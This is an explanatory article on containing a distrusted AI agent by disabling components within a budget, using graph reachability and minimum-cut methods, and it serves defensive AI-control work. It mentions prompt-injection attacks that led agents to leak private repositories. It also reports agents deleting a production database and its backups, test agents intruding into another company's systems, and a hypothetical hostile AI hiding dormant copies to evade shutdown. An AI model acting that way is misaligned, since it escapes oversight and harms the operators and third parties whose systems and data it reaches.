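# Containing AI agents by disabling components under a budget: reachability and graph-based analysis

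## An agent, its routes to critical resources, and a limited number of shutdowns

An AI agent is an AI model together with a program that connects it to files, accounts and tools and controls which of its requests go through. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups, alongside code runners, message queues, databases, stored credentials and outside services. Each of these components passes data or authority to others. An agent without direct access to a customer database may therefore still reach it, for instance through a code runner that holds the database's password.

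When operators stop trusting an agent that is already running, they can try to contain it by reducing what it can reach. They can switch everything off, or disable a few components chosen to cut the agent's routes to the most critical resources. Every shutdown has drawbacks, so operators can make only a limited number, and choosing which components to disable becomes an optimisation problem on a graph. Much of the theory is older than AI agents and comes from work on fires, epidemics and computer networks.

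### Why disable only part of a deployment

Shutting down the whole deployment stops the agent, and for a small internal tool it may well be the right choice. But it also causes lost work, meaning legitimate activity that stops because a component it needed was disabled. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured this loss on test workflows in which seven agents worked across three sites and one of them produced faulty output. They used the controls of A2A, Google's toolkit for agents that hand tasks to one another, to cancel every task as soon as an alert fired. This prevented all further harmful actions in all 42 runs but preserved none of the healthy work that was at risk.

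Blocking all access at the resource itself is hardly better. In a smart-home service that the same group built, a corrupted schedule led an assistant to send wrong commands to a lamp. Blocking all commands to all devices protected the lamp, but it also blocked commands from a separate automation agent that had never read the schedule.

Official advice gives lost work less weight. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies in four other countries. CyberScoop quotes its recommendation that organisations plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An operator who follows this advice will accept more disruption. But some services are dangerous to stop, so the harm from a shutdown can go beyond lost efficiency. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes this point in *AI Loss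 of Control Incident Management* about the most extreme cases, where containment might mean cutting power or networks and so disrupting medical, food and water supplies. He proposes escalating from isolating particular systems, through network disruption, to shutting down infrastructure, with a higher authority approving each step. He bases this framework on analogies with nuclear strategy, market halts and reactor shutdowns, and offers no trials of it. The case for a proportionate response does not depend on such trials, and it applies to a company's servers as much as to a national grid.

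### Why stopping the suspect agent may not suffice

At the other extreme, operators could stop only the agent they distrust. When Zhan and colleagues did this, no harmful action followed the alert in 12 of 42 runs. In the other 30, every harmful action came from another agent that had read the faulty output before the alert. The workers followed fixed plans, and the experimenters chose the faults and the timing of the alert, so the proportion describes their test workflows, not the failure rate in deployed systems. But the same kind of failure could occur in other systems where agents act on each other's output.

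In the smart-home service, rejecting the corrupted schedule at its source no longer prevented any wrong lamp commands once the assistant had been serving users for 15 seconds. By then, 15 of its 81 tasks had typically already used the schedule, and seven wrong commands had gone out. Thirteen more followed whether or not the schedule was rejected, because the assistant had the bad entry in its memory and no longer needed the original.

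None of this requires an agent to intend harm. Corrupted information affects the agents downstream in the same way whether it comes from a compromise, a hallucination, a tool error or a poisoned document. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a paper on auditing multi-agent systems on a limited budget, calls any agent that produces such information "malicious", whatever the cause.

Copies are another difficulty, because other instances of the agent may be running or may start later. In July 2026, new agents at OpenAI took no more than two days to rebuild a message board that their halted predecessors had improvised. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system could hide dormant copies of itself on other devices, to start again once the operators relax. This scenario is hypothetical, but it explains why he treats containing a system and eliminating it as separate tasks.

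Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* observes that an order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. It recommends drills in which an organisation tells agents to stand down while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access. Disabling a component blocks the routes through it whether or not the agent obeys. This also stops the agent's copies and agents that have read its output from using those routes, as long as the component stays off and no new route appears.

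### The deployment as a directed graph

These routes can be mapped as a *directed graph*, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, where each edge is an arrow from one node to another. Here the nodes are the components of the deployment: agents, tools, credentials, memory stores, queues, servers and services. An edge from one component to another means that whoever acts through the first can read, change or command the second. Edges have a direction because this power can run only one way. For example, a ticketing tool may be able to issue refunds through a payment service that has no power over the ticketing tool.

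A *path* is a chain of arrows, each starting where the previous one ends. The *source* is the component or set of components where the suspect agent already acts or that its output has already influenced. In the smart-home service after the late alert, the source would include the assistant and the planner that supplied the bad schedule. The defender cannot solve the problem by deleting the source from the map, because the influence is already there. The agent's *reach* is the set of components that paths from the source lead to.

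It is easy to underestimate which resources an agent can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts a practitioner's report that in spring 2026 an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, along with its backups, because the same credentials opened both. Only the practitioner's own account supports the story, but it describes a defect that is simple to test for, in which one identity could reach both the database and its backup even though they looked separate on the architecture diagram. Jarmak concludes that a review has to follow every credential, network path and delegation to the resources behind it, because a list of the tools named in the agent's instructions will miss some of those resources.

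A *critical resource* is a component that the agent must not reach and that must keep running. Without the second condition, the defender could protect the customer database by turning it off. *Disabling* a component means switching it off so that no path can pass through it. Each disabling has a *cost*, a number representing what the operators lose, such as halted work, staff time or money. The *budget* is the upper limit on the total cost.

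### Three components and four critical resources

Suppose an agent can reach a code runner, a message queue and a ticketing tool. The code runner and the message queue each lead to the same three critical resources: the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline (the system that puts new software into service). The ticketing tool leads only to a fourth critical resource, the payment service. The defender has a budget of two shutdowns and can disable any of the three components in the middle, but not the agent or the critical resources.

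With nothing disabled, the agent reaches all four critical resources. The defender can afford any pair of shutdowns, and there are three pairs:

| Disabled | Critical resources still reachable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code runner and message queue | Payment service | 1 |
| Code runner and ticketing tool | Customer database, file backup and deployment pipeline, all through the message queue | 3 |
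| Message queue and ticketing tool | Customer database, file backup and deployment pipeline, all through the code runner | 3 |

The code runner and the message queue lead to the same resources, so disabling only one of them protects nothing. Disabling both protects three resources. The ticketing tool is the only route to the payment service, so disabling it protects exactly one resource, whatever else is disabled. The example also has the flaw that Jarmak describes, since any component that leads to the database also leads to its backup.

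### The budgeted reach problem

The general task has the same form. The defender has a list of *switches*, a switch being one action that disables a component, a connection, or several of them together. Revoking a shared credential, for instance, may close many connections at once. The *budgeted reach problem* is to choose switches whose total cost stays within the budget, so that the total weight of the critical resources still reachable is as small as possible. As a formula:

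$$\min_{X \subseteq A,\;\; \sum_{a \in X} c(a)\, \le\, B} \;\;\; \sum_{t \,\in\, T \,\cap\, \mathrm{Reach}(S,\; G - X)} w(t)$$

Here *G* is the graph of the deployment, *S* the source and *T* the set of critical resources. *A* is the set of available switches, *c*(*a*) the cost of switch *a*, and *B* the budget. *X* is the set of switches the defender chooses, and *G* − *X* is the graph that remains after they act. The weight *w*(*t*) is how bad it would be for the agent to reach resource *t*. In the example every weight is 1 and the minimum exposed weight is 1. Different weights can change which pair of switches is best. If the payment service had weight 5 and the others kept weight 1, disabling the code runner and the message queue would leave a weight of 5 exposed, while disabling either of the other pairs would leave 3.

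*The Firebreak Problem* (Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest classical problem, which comes from outside AI. A fire breaks out at one node of a network. The defender fortifies *k* other nodes, once, and the fire then spreads to every node they do not block it from reaching. The problem is to decide whether some choice of *k* nodes saves at least *t* others. This simplifies the budgeted reach problem in several ways: connections run both ways, all nodes cost the same to fortify and count the same when saved, and the defender may fortify any node except the burning one. *A graph theoretical approach to the firebreak locating problem* (2021) restores unequal costs, unequal values and a budget, although its defender cuts edges instead of fortifying nodes. Results about firebreaks are informative about agent deployments, but each has to be checked under the changed assumptions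 before anyone relies on it.

Barnetson and colleagues note that the problem is easy when the budget *k* is at least the number of the fire's immediate neighbours, because the defender can fortify all of them and stop the fire from spreading. The agent in the example has three immediate neighbours, so a budget of 3 would be enough to contain it, but a budget of 2 would require choosing which components to disable. In a real deployment, this shortcut also works unless the agent connects directly to a critical resource or to another component that nobody can switch off.

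The budgeted reach problem also differs from the better-known *critical node problem*, which *Parameterized Critical Node Cut Revisited* (2025) defines as deleting at most *k* nodes so that at most *x* pairs of the remaining nodes stay connected. That problem has no source node, so separating two harmless components counts as much as separating the agent from the customer database.

Three pairs are easy to compare by hand, but with 100 components of equal cost and a budget for 10 of them, the defender has more than 17 trillion possible choices and needs a faster method than trying them all. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the input. An *approximation guarantee* is a proof that, on any input, a method's answer is within a stated factor of the best possible one.

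### The lowest cost that leaves nothing reachable

The budgeted reach problem fixes the budget and minimises what remains reachable. The defender can instead require that nothing critical remain reachable and minimise the budget needed. A set of disabled components or connections that achieves this is a *cut*, and the set that uses the least budget is a *minimum cut*. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) points out that in a directed graph only the arrows leading from the source's side to the other side count towards the cut. A defender therefore doesn't need to close a connection that runs from the customer database back towards the agent.

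Zhan and colleagues use this version in their containment system. It looks for the set of switches that stops the least healthy work while leaving no path from contaminated work to any protected action. Their formula has no budget and requires total separation, however much healthy work that stops. *Approximation Algorithms and Hardness of the k-Route Cut Problem* (2011) describes two more flexible problems. In one, the budget is fixed and the goal is to leave as few nodes as possible on the source's side of the cut. In the other, the number of nodes on that side is limited and the goal is to find the cut that needs the smallest budget. Both problems count all nodes on the source's side, whether or not they are critical.

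In the example, the minimum cut consists of all three middle components, so a defender with a budget of two shutdowns cannot protect every critical resource. The minimum cut doesn't show which two components to disable. Any two of the three fit the budget, but two of the three possible pairs leave the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline exposed.

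## Mapping the deployment: what each component reaches and which ones can be switched off

A map that leaves out routes can lead the defender to disable the wrong components. Suppose the example map omitted the arrows from the message queue. The code runner would then look like the only route to the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline, so the defender would disable the code runner and the ticketing tool. The map would show no critical resource within the agent's reach, but in the real deployment the agent could still reach three of the four through the queue. The defender would have used the whole budget on one of the two worst pairs.

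### Components and arrows

A map begins with a list of components and the ways they act on one another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of component: agents, tools, users, and the databases that agents search for documents. These connect in five ways. A user sends an agent a request, an agent calls a tool, a tool returns a result, a database returns a document, and one agent sends a message to another. Each connection can carry an attack. For example, a tool's result may contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows, an attack called *prompt injection*.

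Messages between agents matter even when the sender has few permissions, because the recipient may have more. If the recipient follows the sender's instructions, the sender has in effect used permissions that nobody gave it. The recipient is then a *confused deputy*, the computer security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

A containment map needs a separate node for anything that operators can switch off separately or that several components share. Memory stores and credentials often need their own nodes for both reasons, whereas Ji and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of the agent.

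Most arrows come from permissions. Following every credential to the resources behind it, as Jarmak recommends, can uncover far more arrows than the agent's current task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. The map therefore needs an arrow to each of those repositories. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack that exploited this excess access, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

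One component can also steer another without permission to command it, and the map needs arrows for this. If a planner writes to a memory store and an assistant acts on what it finds there, the planner can steer the assistant. Reading therefore creates two connections, because the reader can learn what the store contains and the contents can steer the reader. If the map showed the store as a single node with arrows in both directions, an agent that could only read it would appear able to steer every other reader. The defender can avoid this by splitting the store into two nodes, one for reading its contents and one for changing them. Read access leads only to the first node, which leads nowhere else unless the contents include a credential. Write access leads to the second node, and from there to every component that acts on the contents. Shutting down the store disables both nodes, so they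 count as one switch.

Deciding how finely to divide components is partly a matter of judgement. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) maps a trading application in which the AI parts must never change the user's settings. The first version of the map marked the function that writes data files as forbidden. Four of the five places where untrusted input could enter then failed the check, because the AI also used that function to write its own activity log. Takashita had to divide the function by the file it writes to, so that writing to the log and writing to the account ledger became separate capabilities.

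### What permissions allow and what logs record

An operator could instead draw the map from logs, with an arrow wherever one component has used another. That map would be much smaller. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents often work through the same kinds of accounts and tokens. A map drawn from the logs of those cloud accounts would omit almost everything they could do. A hijacked agent may look for the omitted permissions, even though it had no reason to use them when it was behaving normally.

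The arrows should therefore follow what the deployment allows, but logs are still useful. They show which components have already acted on the suspect agent's output and so count as part of the source. Zhan and colleagues' containment system keeps records of this kind. Logs also show which connections legitimate work depends on, and so how much work would be lost with each shutdown.

A map based on permissions can contain arrows that no agent could use, for example because a filter blocks the request. A false arrow is usually less harmful than a missing one, since it leads the defender to close a route that was never open. If the budget is tight, however, closing that route may leave too little to close a real one.

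### Actions that need two things at once

In an ordinary directed graph, one arrow is enough to reach a component, but some actions need input from several components. Suppose the agent can reach both the ticketing tool and a separate approval service, and the payment service in the example pays a refund only if it receives both a request from the ticketing tool and an approval token from the approval service. Two ordinary arrows into the payment service would wrongly imply that either component could obtain a refund alone.

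The remedy is to add a *joint node* for the refund, with arrows from the ticketing tool and the approval service, and one arrow onward to the payment service. If *X* is the set of disabled components, the agent's reach is now the smallest set *R* that contains the source and satisfies two rules:

- An ordinary component outside *X* belongs to *R* if at least one arrow leads to it from a member of *R*.
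- A joint node belongs to *R* only if every arrow into it comes from a member of *R*.

To compute *R*, the defender starts with the source and adds every node the rules allow until no more qualify. If either the ticketing tool or the approval service is off, the joint node never qualifies, and the agent cannot reach the payment service. The defender can therefore choose the less disruptive shutdown. Stopping the approval service, for instance, would block refunds but let staff keep using the ticketing tool for everything else.

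With ordinary arrows, the minimum cut in this extended example has four components: the code runner, the message queue, the ticketing tool and the approval service. With the joint node, it has three. Using ordinary arrows is safe, because any cut that works on that map also works when the action needs both prerequisites, but it means disabling one more component than necessary. It is dangerous to map two prerequisites as jointly required when either is enough, because a single shutdown will then appear to protect a resource that the agent can still reach.

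Once the agent has copied a password into its memory, it can still use the password after the defender shuts down the store that held it, so the defender has to revoke the password itself. Parkinson and colleagues note that information likewise stays in an agent's working context after the agent loses the right to read it. Their proposed access scheme therefore keeps a session marked as having held sensitive data until someone discards its context. On the map, a prerequisite that the agent already holds belongs to the source. If the action has only one other prerequisite, an ordinary arrow from that prerequisite replaces the joint node.

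### Three tools for mapping AI agents

Three recent tools produce parts of such a map automatically. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for analysing attacks on computer networks. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches an agent's code for exploitable routes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies who must take part before a sensitive action can happen.

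| Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG, by Gandhi and colleagues | Description of the agents and their connections; database of known model vulnerabilities | Graph of attack steps, with risk scores for agents and paths | Two applications, with three and five agents |
| AgentLens, by Lv and colleagues | Source code, configuration files and vulnerability reports | Paths from entry points to critical operations, each tried out on the running agent | Five coding agents; 20 known flaws in another agent |
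| AuthorityLens, by Chen and colleagues | List of sensitive outcomes; rules and code of a particular product version | Smallest groups of participants able to bring about each outcome | 13 configurations of three coding agents |

ATAG is the closest to the joint nodes described above. It describes a deployment as a list of facts, such as "this agent passes its output to that one", and rules that derive new facts. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and rules with the same conclusion act as alternatives. In the first test application, a trip planner, the agent that takes the user's request is open to prompt injection if it accepts user input, its model has a known vulnerability, and nothing filters the input. That conclusion is a condition for compromising the agent that searches the web, which in turn is a condition for misleading the agent that writes the itinerary. Adding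 an input filter makes the first rule fail, and the two later steps fail with it, so the defender can break the chain without shutting anything down.

ATAG's graphs reproduced an attack that made the trip planner send a traveller to a dangerous place, and another that made an email assistant leak confidential messages. This is weak evidence that the tool finds unknown attack routes, because Gandhi and colleagues devised both attacks and wrote the rules to describe them. Their vulnerability database has 44 records, drawn from three papers and their own experiments, and they leave larger systems to future work.

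ATAG's risk score for an agent can also mislead a defender who uses it to choose which components to shut down. The tool calculates the score by multiplying the agent's number of connections by the success rate of known attacks on its model. In the example from the previous section, the code runner and the message queue each have more connections than the ticketing tool. Yet a defender who can shut down only one component should choose the ticketing tool, because if either of the other two is disabled, the other can take its place.

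AgentLens uses a finer-grained graph, whose nodes are the functions and classes in an agent's program. It marks known or suspected weaknesses on the nodes and records the filters and permission checks an attacker would have to pass. It follows the arrows from entry points, such as a prompt or an uploaded file, to critical operations, such as running a system command. For each path, a language model writes an attack and a conversation of up to five turns to deliver it, and AgentLens runs this against the real agent. On five widely used coding agents, it found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

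Lv and colleagues could not say how many vulnerabilities they had missed in those five agents, because nobody has a complete list. They therefore tested AgentLens on 20 flaws that others had already found in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms, while the same language model without the graph found at most two in any of three attempts. This is good evidence that the graph helps, but AgentLens still missed a quarter of the flaws.

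AgentLens is built to find vulnerabilities, so its list of paths is not enough for a defender planning shutdowns. When several paths share the same entry point, critical operation and weaknesses, AgentLens keeps only one, which is enough to prove that an attack works. A defender has to block all of them, and therefore needs the full graph from which AgentLens extracts its paths. The defender also should not delete an arrow from that graph because one attempted attack failed, since the results depend on which attacks the model writes. In five runs on the coding agent Aider, with the graph unchanged, AgentLens confirmed between seven and eight vulnerabilities.

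In AuthorityLens, Chen and colleagues started from 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and looked for every *minimal sufficient coalition* for each one. This is a group of participants that can bring about the outcome together, but not if any one of them is removed. The participants are the user, the main assistant, any helper agents it starts, and any model that reviews its requests. To prevent an outcome by removing participants, the defender must remove at least one member of every coalition for it.

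In the approval mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible, and 279 of them needed both the assistant and the user. A user who refused every request would block those 279 without shutting anything down. In full-access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. If the assistant is the source, no participant is left to remove, so the defender has to disable tools, connections or credentials. Approval protects little if users grant it routinely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

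Planning modes restrict what an agent may do while it drafts a plan, and their effect depends heavily on which components they disable. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from using its ordinary file editor but leaves it a *shell*, a tool that runs typed system commands. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. If a defender can disable only one tool, the shell is usually the first to consider.

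Chen and colleagues point out that overlooking a route can only make a system look less capable than it is, so their counts of possible outcomes are lower bounds. Their coalitions also leave out memory stores, message queues and credentials. A defender would have to add those before using the results to decide which components to shut down.

### Blast radius

Security engineers often use the term *blast radius* for the damage that one compromised component can do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives it an exact definition for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent *p* has a set *P*(*p*) of resources it has permission to use. Operators give every resource *r* a damage score *d*(*r*) between 0 and 1, and give every agent an allowance *m*(*p*), of which it has already used *u*(*p*). The maximal blast radius is then

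$$BR(p) = \{\, r \in P(p) \;:\; d(r) \le m(p) - u(p) \,\}$$

The blast radius is the set of permitted resources that the agent's remaining allowance can cover individually. Suppose an agent has 0.5 of its allowance left and permission to use a customer database with score 0.6, a file backup with score 0.4 and a payment service with score 0.3. Its blast radius consists of the backup and the payment service. The formula checks each resource separately, so it includes both even though using both would take 0.7, more than the agent has left.

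Muruaga proves that this set never grows as one agent delegates to another. The proof relies on a trusted program outside the agents that gives each new agent only permissions the delegating agent had and carries over the allowance already used. Where nothing enforces these limits, an agent can extend its reach by messaging a better-connected agent, as in the confused-deputy case.

Muruaga's system also bans certain combinations of permitted actions. An agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but not to do both in one session. A leak is another action with two prerequisites, and blocking either one prevents it. Muruaga tested the system by inserting an attack into the agent's sequence of tool calls, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%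 to zero in all four task areas. The controls also reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee covers only combinations that have been listed in advance.

### How much maps miss

The most direct measurements of missing routes come from Takashita's tests of his own systems. His trading application already had a safety test, which searched one source file for a *deny-list* of forbidden names. Takashita replaced this with a reachability check, which starts at each place where untrusted input enters the program and follows function calls to everything they can reach. He then planted eight security holes. One called the order function under another name, another reached it through a helper function, and a third wrote directly to the ledger file. The reachability check caught all eight, and the deny-list caught two.

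The deny-list was also out of date. It banned a function name that appeared nowhere in the program but omitted the functions that placed and sold orders. The reachability check scored eight out of eight, but the test favoured it because the person who built the check also chose the holes.

Takashita also ran the checker on a second, harder application, a note-taking program whose interface could call 38 functions. The checker first reported that three of them led to a dangerous operation, but it reported 11 after two faults were fixed. It did not account for one of the ways in which parts of the program send each other messages, and it did not handle an alternative spelling of some module names. Even 11 may be too low, since a third fault could still hide some routes. The first map of an unfamiliar system can therefore miss most of the functions that lead to dangerous operations, even when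 the method is sound.

Takashita also asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools during one session. It found 143. Only 43 of them (30%) were visible at the start, and the others appeared after the agent searched for them. He had the agent sort the tools by ten types of effect, from writing files to contacting people. The 43 visible tools already covered all ten types, so the hidden tools only added other ways to produce the same types of effect.

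For each effect, he then removed every tool listed as producing it, except the shell. Five of the ten effects remained possible through the shell: writing files, starting processes, using the network, changing the repository and reading secrets. For reading secrets, the shell was the only tool listed, so the test removed nothing. The other five effects, which included publishing and contacting people, became impossible because each required both a tool and a credential, and the shell did not have the credentials.

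Removing the shell alone would have stopped only one effect, reading secrets, because the agent could produce every other effect with another tool. To stop the agent from writing files, for example, a defender would have to disable both the shell and the file-writing tools.

These figures come from two applications by one author and a single session with one agent. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and the inventory did not account for permission checks that might have blocked individual calls. The figures show how such gaps arise, but the gaps may be larger or smaller in other deployments. Takashita's separate work on connections that open and close over time is another reason to distrust a single inspection.

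### Which components have a switch, and who holds it

A complete map may contain many components that the defender cannot disable. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Two events from the summer of 2026 illustrate the problem.

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so its only option was to withdraw both models from everyone, which caused far more disruption than the order required. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could have done so, but it did not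 trace the intrusion to its agents until four days later.

The switches are therefore not the same as the components, and the map should record who controls each switch. A company can usually stop its own agents and code runners. It can't shut down a supplier's payment service, but it can revoke the credential its agents use there, which closes the connection and leaves the service running for other customers. Parkinson and colleagues assign this kind of control to the system that issues credentials, which can narrow or withdraw them without changing the resource.

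The law does little to ensure that such switches exist. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. None of the 40 fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar mechanism. Perez says such requirements rarely specify who may use the mechanism, on what grounds, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

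Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents. The 80% is not the failure rate of stops in general, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out any system that someone stopped before it did harm. The finding about agents suggests that operators often lack a working switch even when they have the authority to use one.

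Perez proposes a legal duty to keep an agentic system stoppable at each point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers to order interruptions in the underlying infrastructure. Until such duties exist, a defender can count on another company's switch only if that company has agreed in advance to use it. Any component without a dependable switch still belongs on the map, because the agent may pass through it, but the defender should give it an infinite disabling cost.

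## Cutting every route at the lowest cost

Finding a minimum cut is easy if every switch stops one component or one connection. The standard method treats the deployment as a network of pipes. Water runs from the source to the critical resources, and each component lets through at most an amount equal to the cost of disabling it. The most water that can get through equals the cost of the minimum cut. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published this result in 1956, after the mathematician T. E. Harris brought them a problem from a model of railway traffic.

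### Turning the map into a network of pipes

The defender first makes three changes to the map:

1. Add an artificial end point, with an arrow leading to it from every critical resource. Cutting the source off from this one point cuts it off from all the critical resources. If the source consists of several components, add an artificial starting point with an arrow to each of them.
2. Split every component into an entry and an exit, with a new edge from the entry to the exit. Arrows into the component now lead to its entry, and arrows out of it now start at its exit.
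3. Give every edge a *capacity*, which is the most it can carry. The edge from a component's entry to its exit gets the cost of disabling that component. A connection that the defender can close separately gets the cost of closing it. All other edges get infinite capacity, including those inside the source, the critical resources and any component without a dependable switch.

The split is necessary because the method removes edges, while a shutdown removes a whole component. Without it, the defender would have to assign a separate cost to each of the code runner's three outgoing edges, even though one shutdown removes all three.

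A *flow* gives each edge an amount no greater than its capacity. At every node except the start and the end, inflow must equal outflow. To find the *maximum flow*, the defender starts with zero flow, looks for a path from start to end with spare capacity on every edge, and sends as much along it as the smallest spare capacity allows. The defender repeats this until no such path is left.

The search can also go backwards along an edge that already carries flow, which cancels that flow and reroutes it. Suppose the code runner could also post to the message queue, and the first path ran from the agent through the runner and then the queue to the customer database. That path would use up the capacity of both components, so it would seem that only one unit could get through. But the search can go from the agent to the queue's entry, back along the edge from the runner's exit, and then from that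 exit to the database. The flow now has one branch through the runner and one through the queue, for a total of two units.

When the search can no longer reach the end point, the defender marks every node the search can still reach. The edges from marked nodes to unmarked ones form the minimum cut. The defender disables each component whose entry-to-exit edge is in the cut.

If the search always takes the path with the fewest edges, the running time is polynomial, growing at worst in proportion to the number of nodes times the square of the number of edges. Faster algorithms exist.

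### Why the maximum flow equals the minimum cut

Any water that reaches the end point has to cross every cut, so no flow can be larger than the total capacity of any cut.

When the search ends, every edge from a marked node to an unmarked node is full, since otherwise the search would have continued along it. Every edge in the opposite direction is empty, since otherwise the search would have followed it backwards. The flow therefore equals the capacity of the cut between marked and unmarked nodes. No cut can have a smaller capacity, because the whole flow must cross every cut.

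In the example, one unit flows through the code runner to the customer database, one through the message queue to the deployment pipeline, and one through the ticketing tool to the payment service. The code runner, message queue and ticketing tool are then full. The search can still reach their entries but not their exits, so the cut consists of these three components and costs 3.

The flow also shows why a budget of 2 is too small, with an argument simple enough to check by hand. No two of the three routes share a switchable component, so two shutdowns always leave at least one route open. In 1927, Karl Menger proved the general result that the smallest number of components that cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no component.

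The method also handles unequal costs. Suppose disabling the ticketing tool costs 4, because support staff use it all day, but closing only its connection to the payment service costs 2. The flow through the ticketing tool is then 2, and the total flow is 4. The minimum cut closes the connection and leaves the ticketing tool running.

Several cuts may have the same lowest cost. If the agent can reach a database only through a code runner and then a message queue, and each costs 1 to disable, disabling either one cuts the route at a cost of 1. Marking nodes from the source gives the cut nearest the source, which here is the code runner. That is usually the better choice for containment because it also keeps the agent from reaching the queue.

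An infinite flow means no cut exists. The agent can then reach a critical resource without passing through anything the defender can switch off.

Joint nodes require an extra step because blocking one prerequisite is enough to stop a joint action. The defender can pick one prerequisite for each joint node, delete the arrows from the others, and compute a minimum cut as usual. Repeating this for every combination of picks and keeping the lowest-cost cut gives the true minimum. With ten joint nodes that each have two prerequisites, this takes 1,024 minimum-cut computations.

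### When one switch stops several components

Suppose the code runner and the ticketing tool use the same credential for all their work, and revoking it costs 1. The defender can now protect all four critical resources with a budget of 2 by revoking the credential and disabling the message queue.

The maximum flow is still 3 because the three routes share no components. But one switch now closes two of them, so the maximum flow no longer equals the lowest cost of cutting every route.

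The defender's savings depend on what the costs measure. If they measure staff time, revoking one credential may well cost no more than stopping one tool. If they measure lost work, revoking the credential should cost about as much as stopping both tools, which brings the total back to 3.

Zhan and colleagues call this version the *grouped cut*. Each switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*) and a set *R*(*a*) of edges that it removes. If *s* is the starting point and *t* the end point, the problem is

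$$\min_{X \subseteq A} \; \sum_{a \in X} c(a) \quad \text{such that no path leads from } s \text{ to } t \text{ in } G \setminus \bigcup_{a \in X} R(a)$$

As before, *A* is the set of available switches and *X* is the set the defender chooses. In operation, their system counts a switch as removing an edge only if the switch can act before the harmful action is completed.

The problem is older than AI agents. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (Zhang and Tang, 2019) describes a version in which every edge has a label, and removing a label removes all the edges that carry it. The task is to separate *s* from *t* by removing as few labels as possible. Researchers working on system security and on computer networks arrived at this version independently. The ordinary minimum cut is the special case in which every edge has a different label. In a deployment, a label could be a credential,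 and its edges would be all the connections that depend on it.

### Why grouping makes the problem hard

Zhan and colleagues show that the grouped cut is NP-hard by comparing it with *Set Cover*, a classic NP-hard problem. The task in Set Cover is to choose as few sets as possible from a given collection so that every item on a list is in at least one chosen set.

Any Set Cover problem can be turned into a containment problem. Each item becomes a route from the source to the end point, with one edge for every set that contains the item. Each set becomes a switch that costs 1 and removes all of that set's edges. Losing one edge closes a route, so each switch closes exactly the routes whose items are in its set. The defender's chosen switches therefore close every route exactly when the corresponding sets cover every item. A fast method for the grouped cut would also solve Set Cover quickly.

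Choosing which components to disable is difficult because starting with the one that closes the most routes can lead to disabling more than necessary. Suppose an agent has six routes to critical resources and uses three credentials. Routes 1, 2 and 3 require credential A, routes 4, 5 and 6 require credential B, and routes 1, 2, 4 and 5 also require credential C. Revoking A and B closes all six routes. Revoking C first closes four routes, but closing routes 3 and 6 then requires revoking both A and B, for a total of three revocations.

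Approximating the minimum is also hard. For Set Cover with *n* items, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within (1 − ε) ln *n* times the minimum, for any fixed ε above zero, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that appear intractable. Each set corresponds to one switch, and all switches have the same cost, so the limit also applies to the grouped cut. The natural logarithm ln *n* is about 4.6 for 100 routes and 6.9 for 1,000. This is a worst-case limit, and many real deployments may be much easier.

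The proof uses a very simple graph in which the routes share no components, every edge belongs to exactly one switch, and every switch costs the same. The difficulty therefore comes only from the grouping of edges under switches, and simplifying the network would not remove it.

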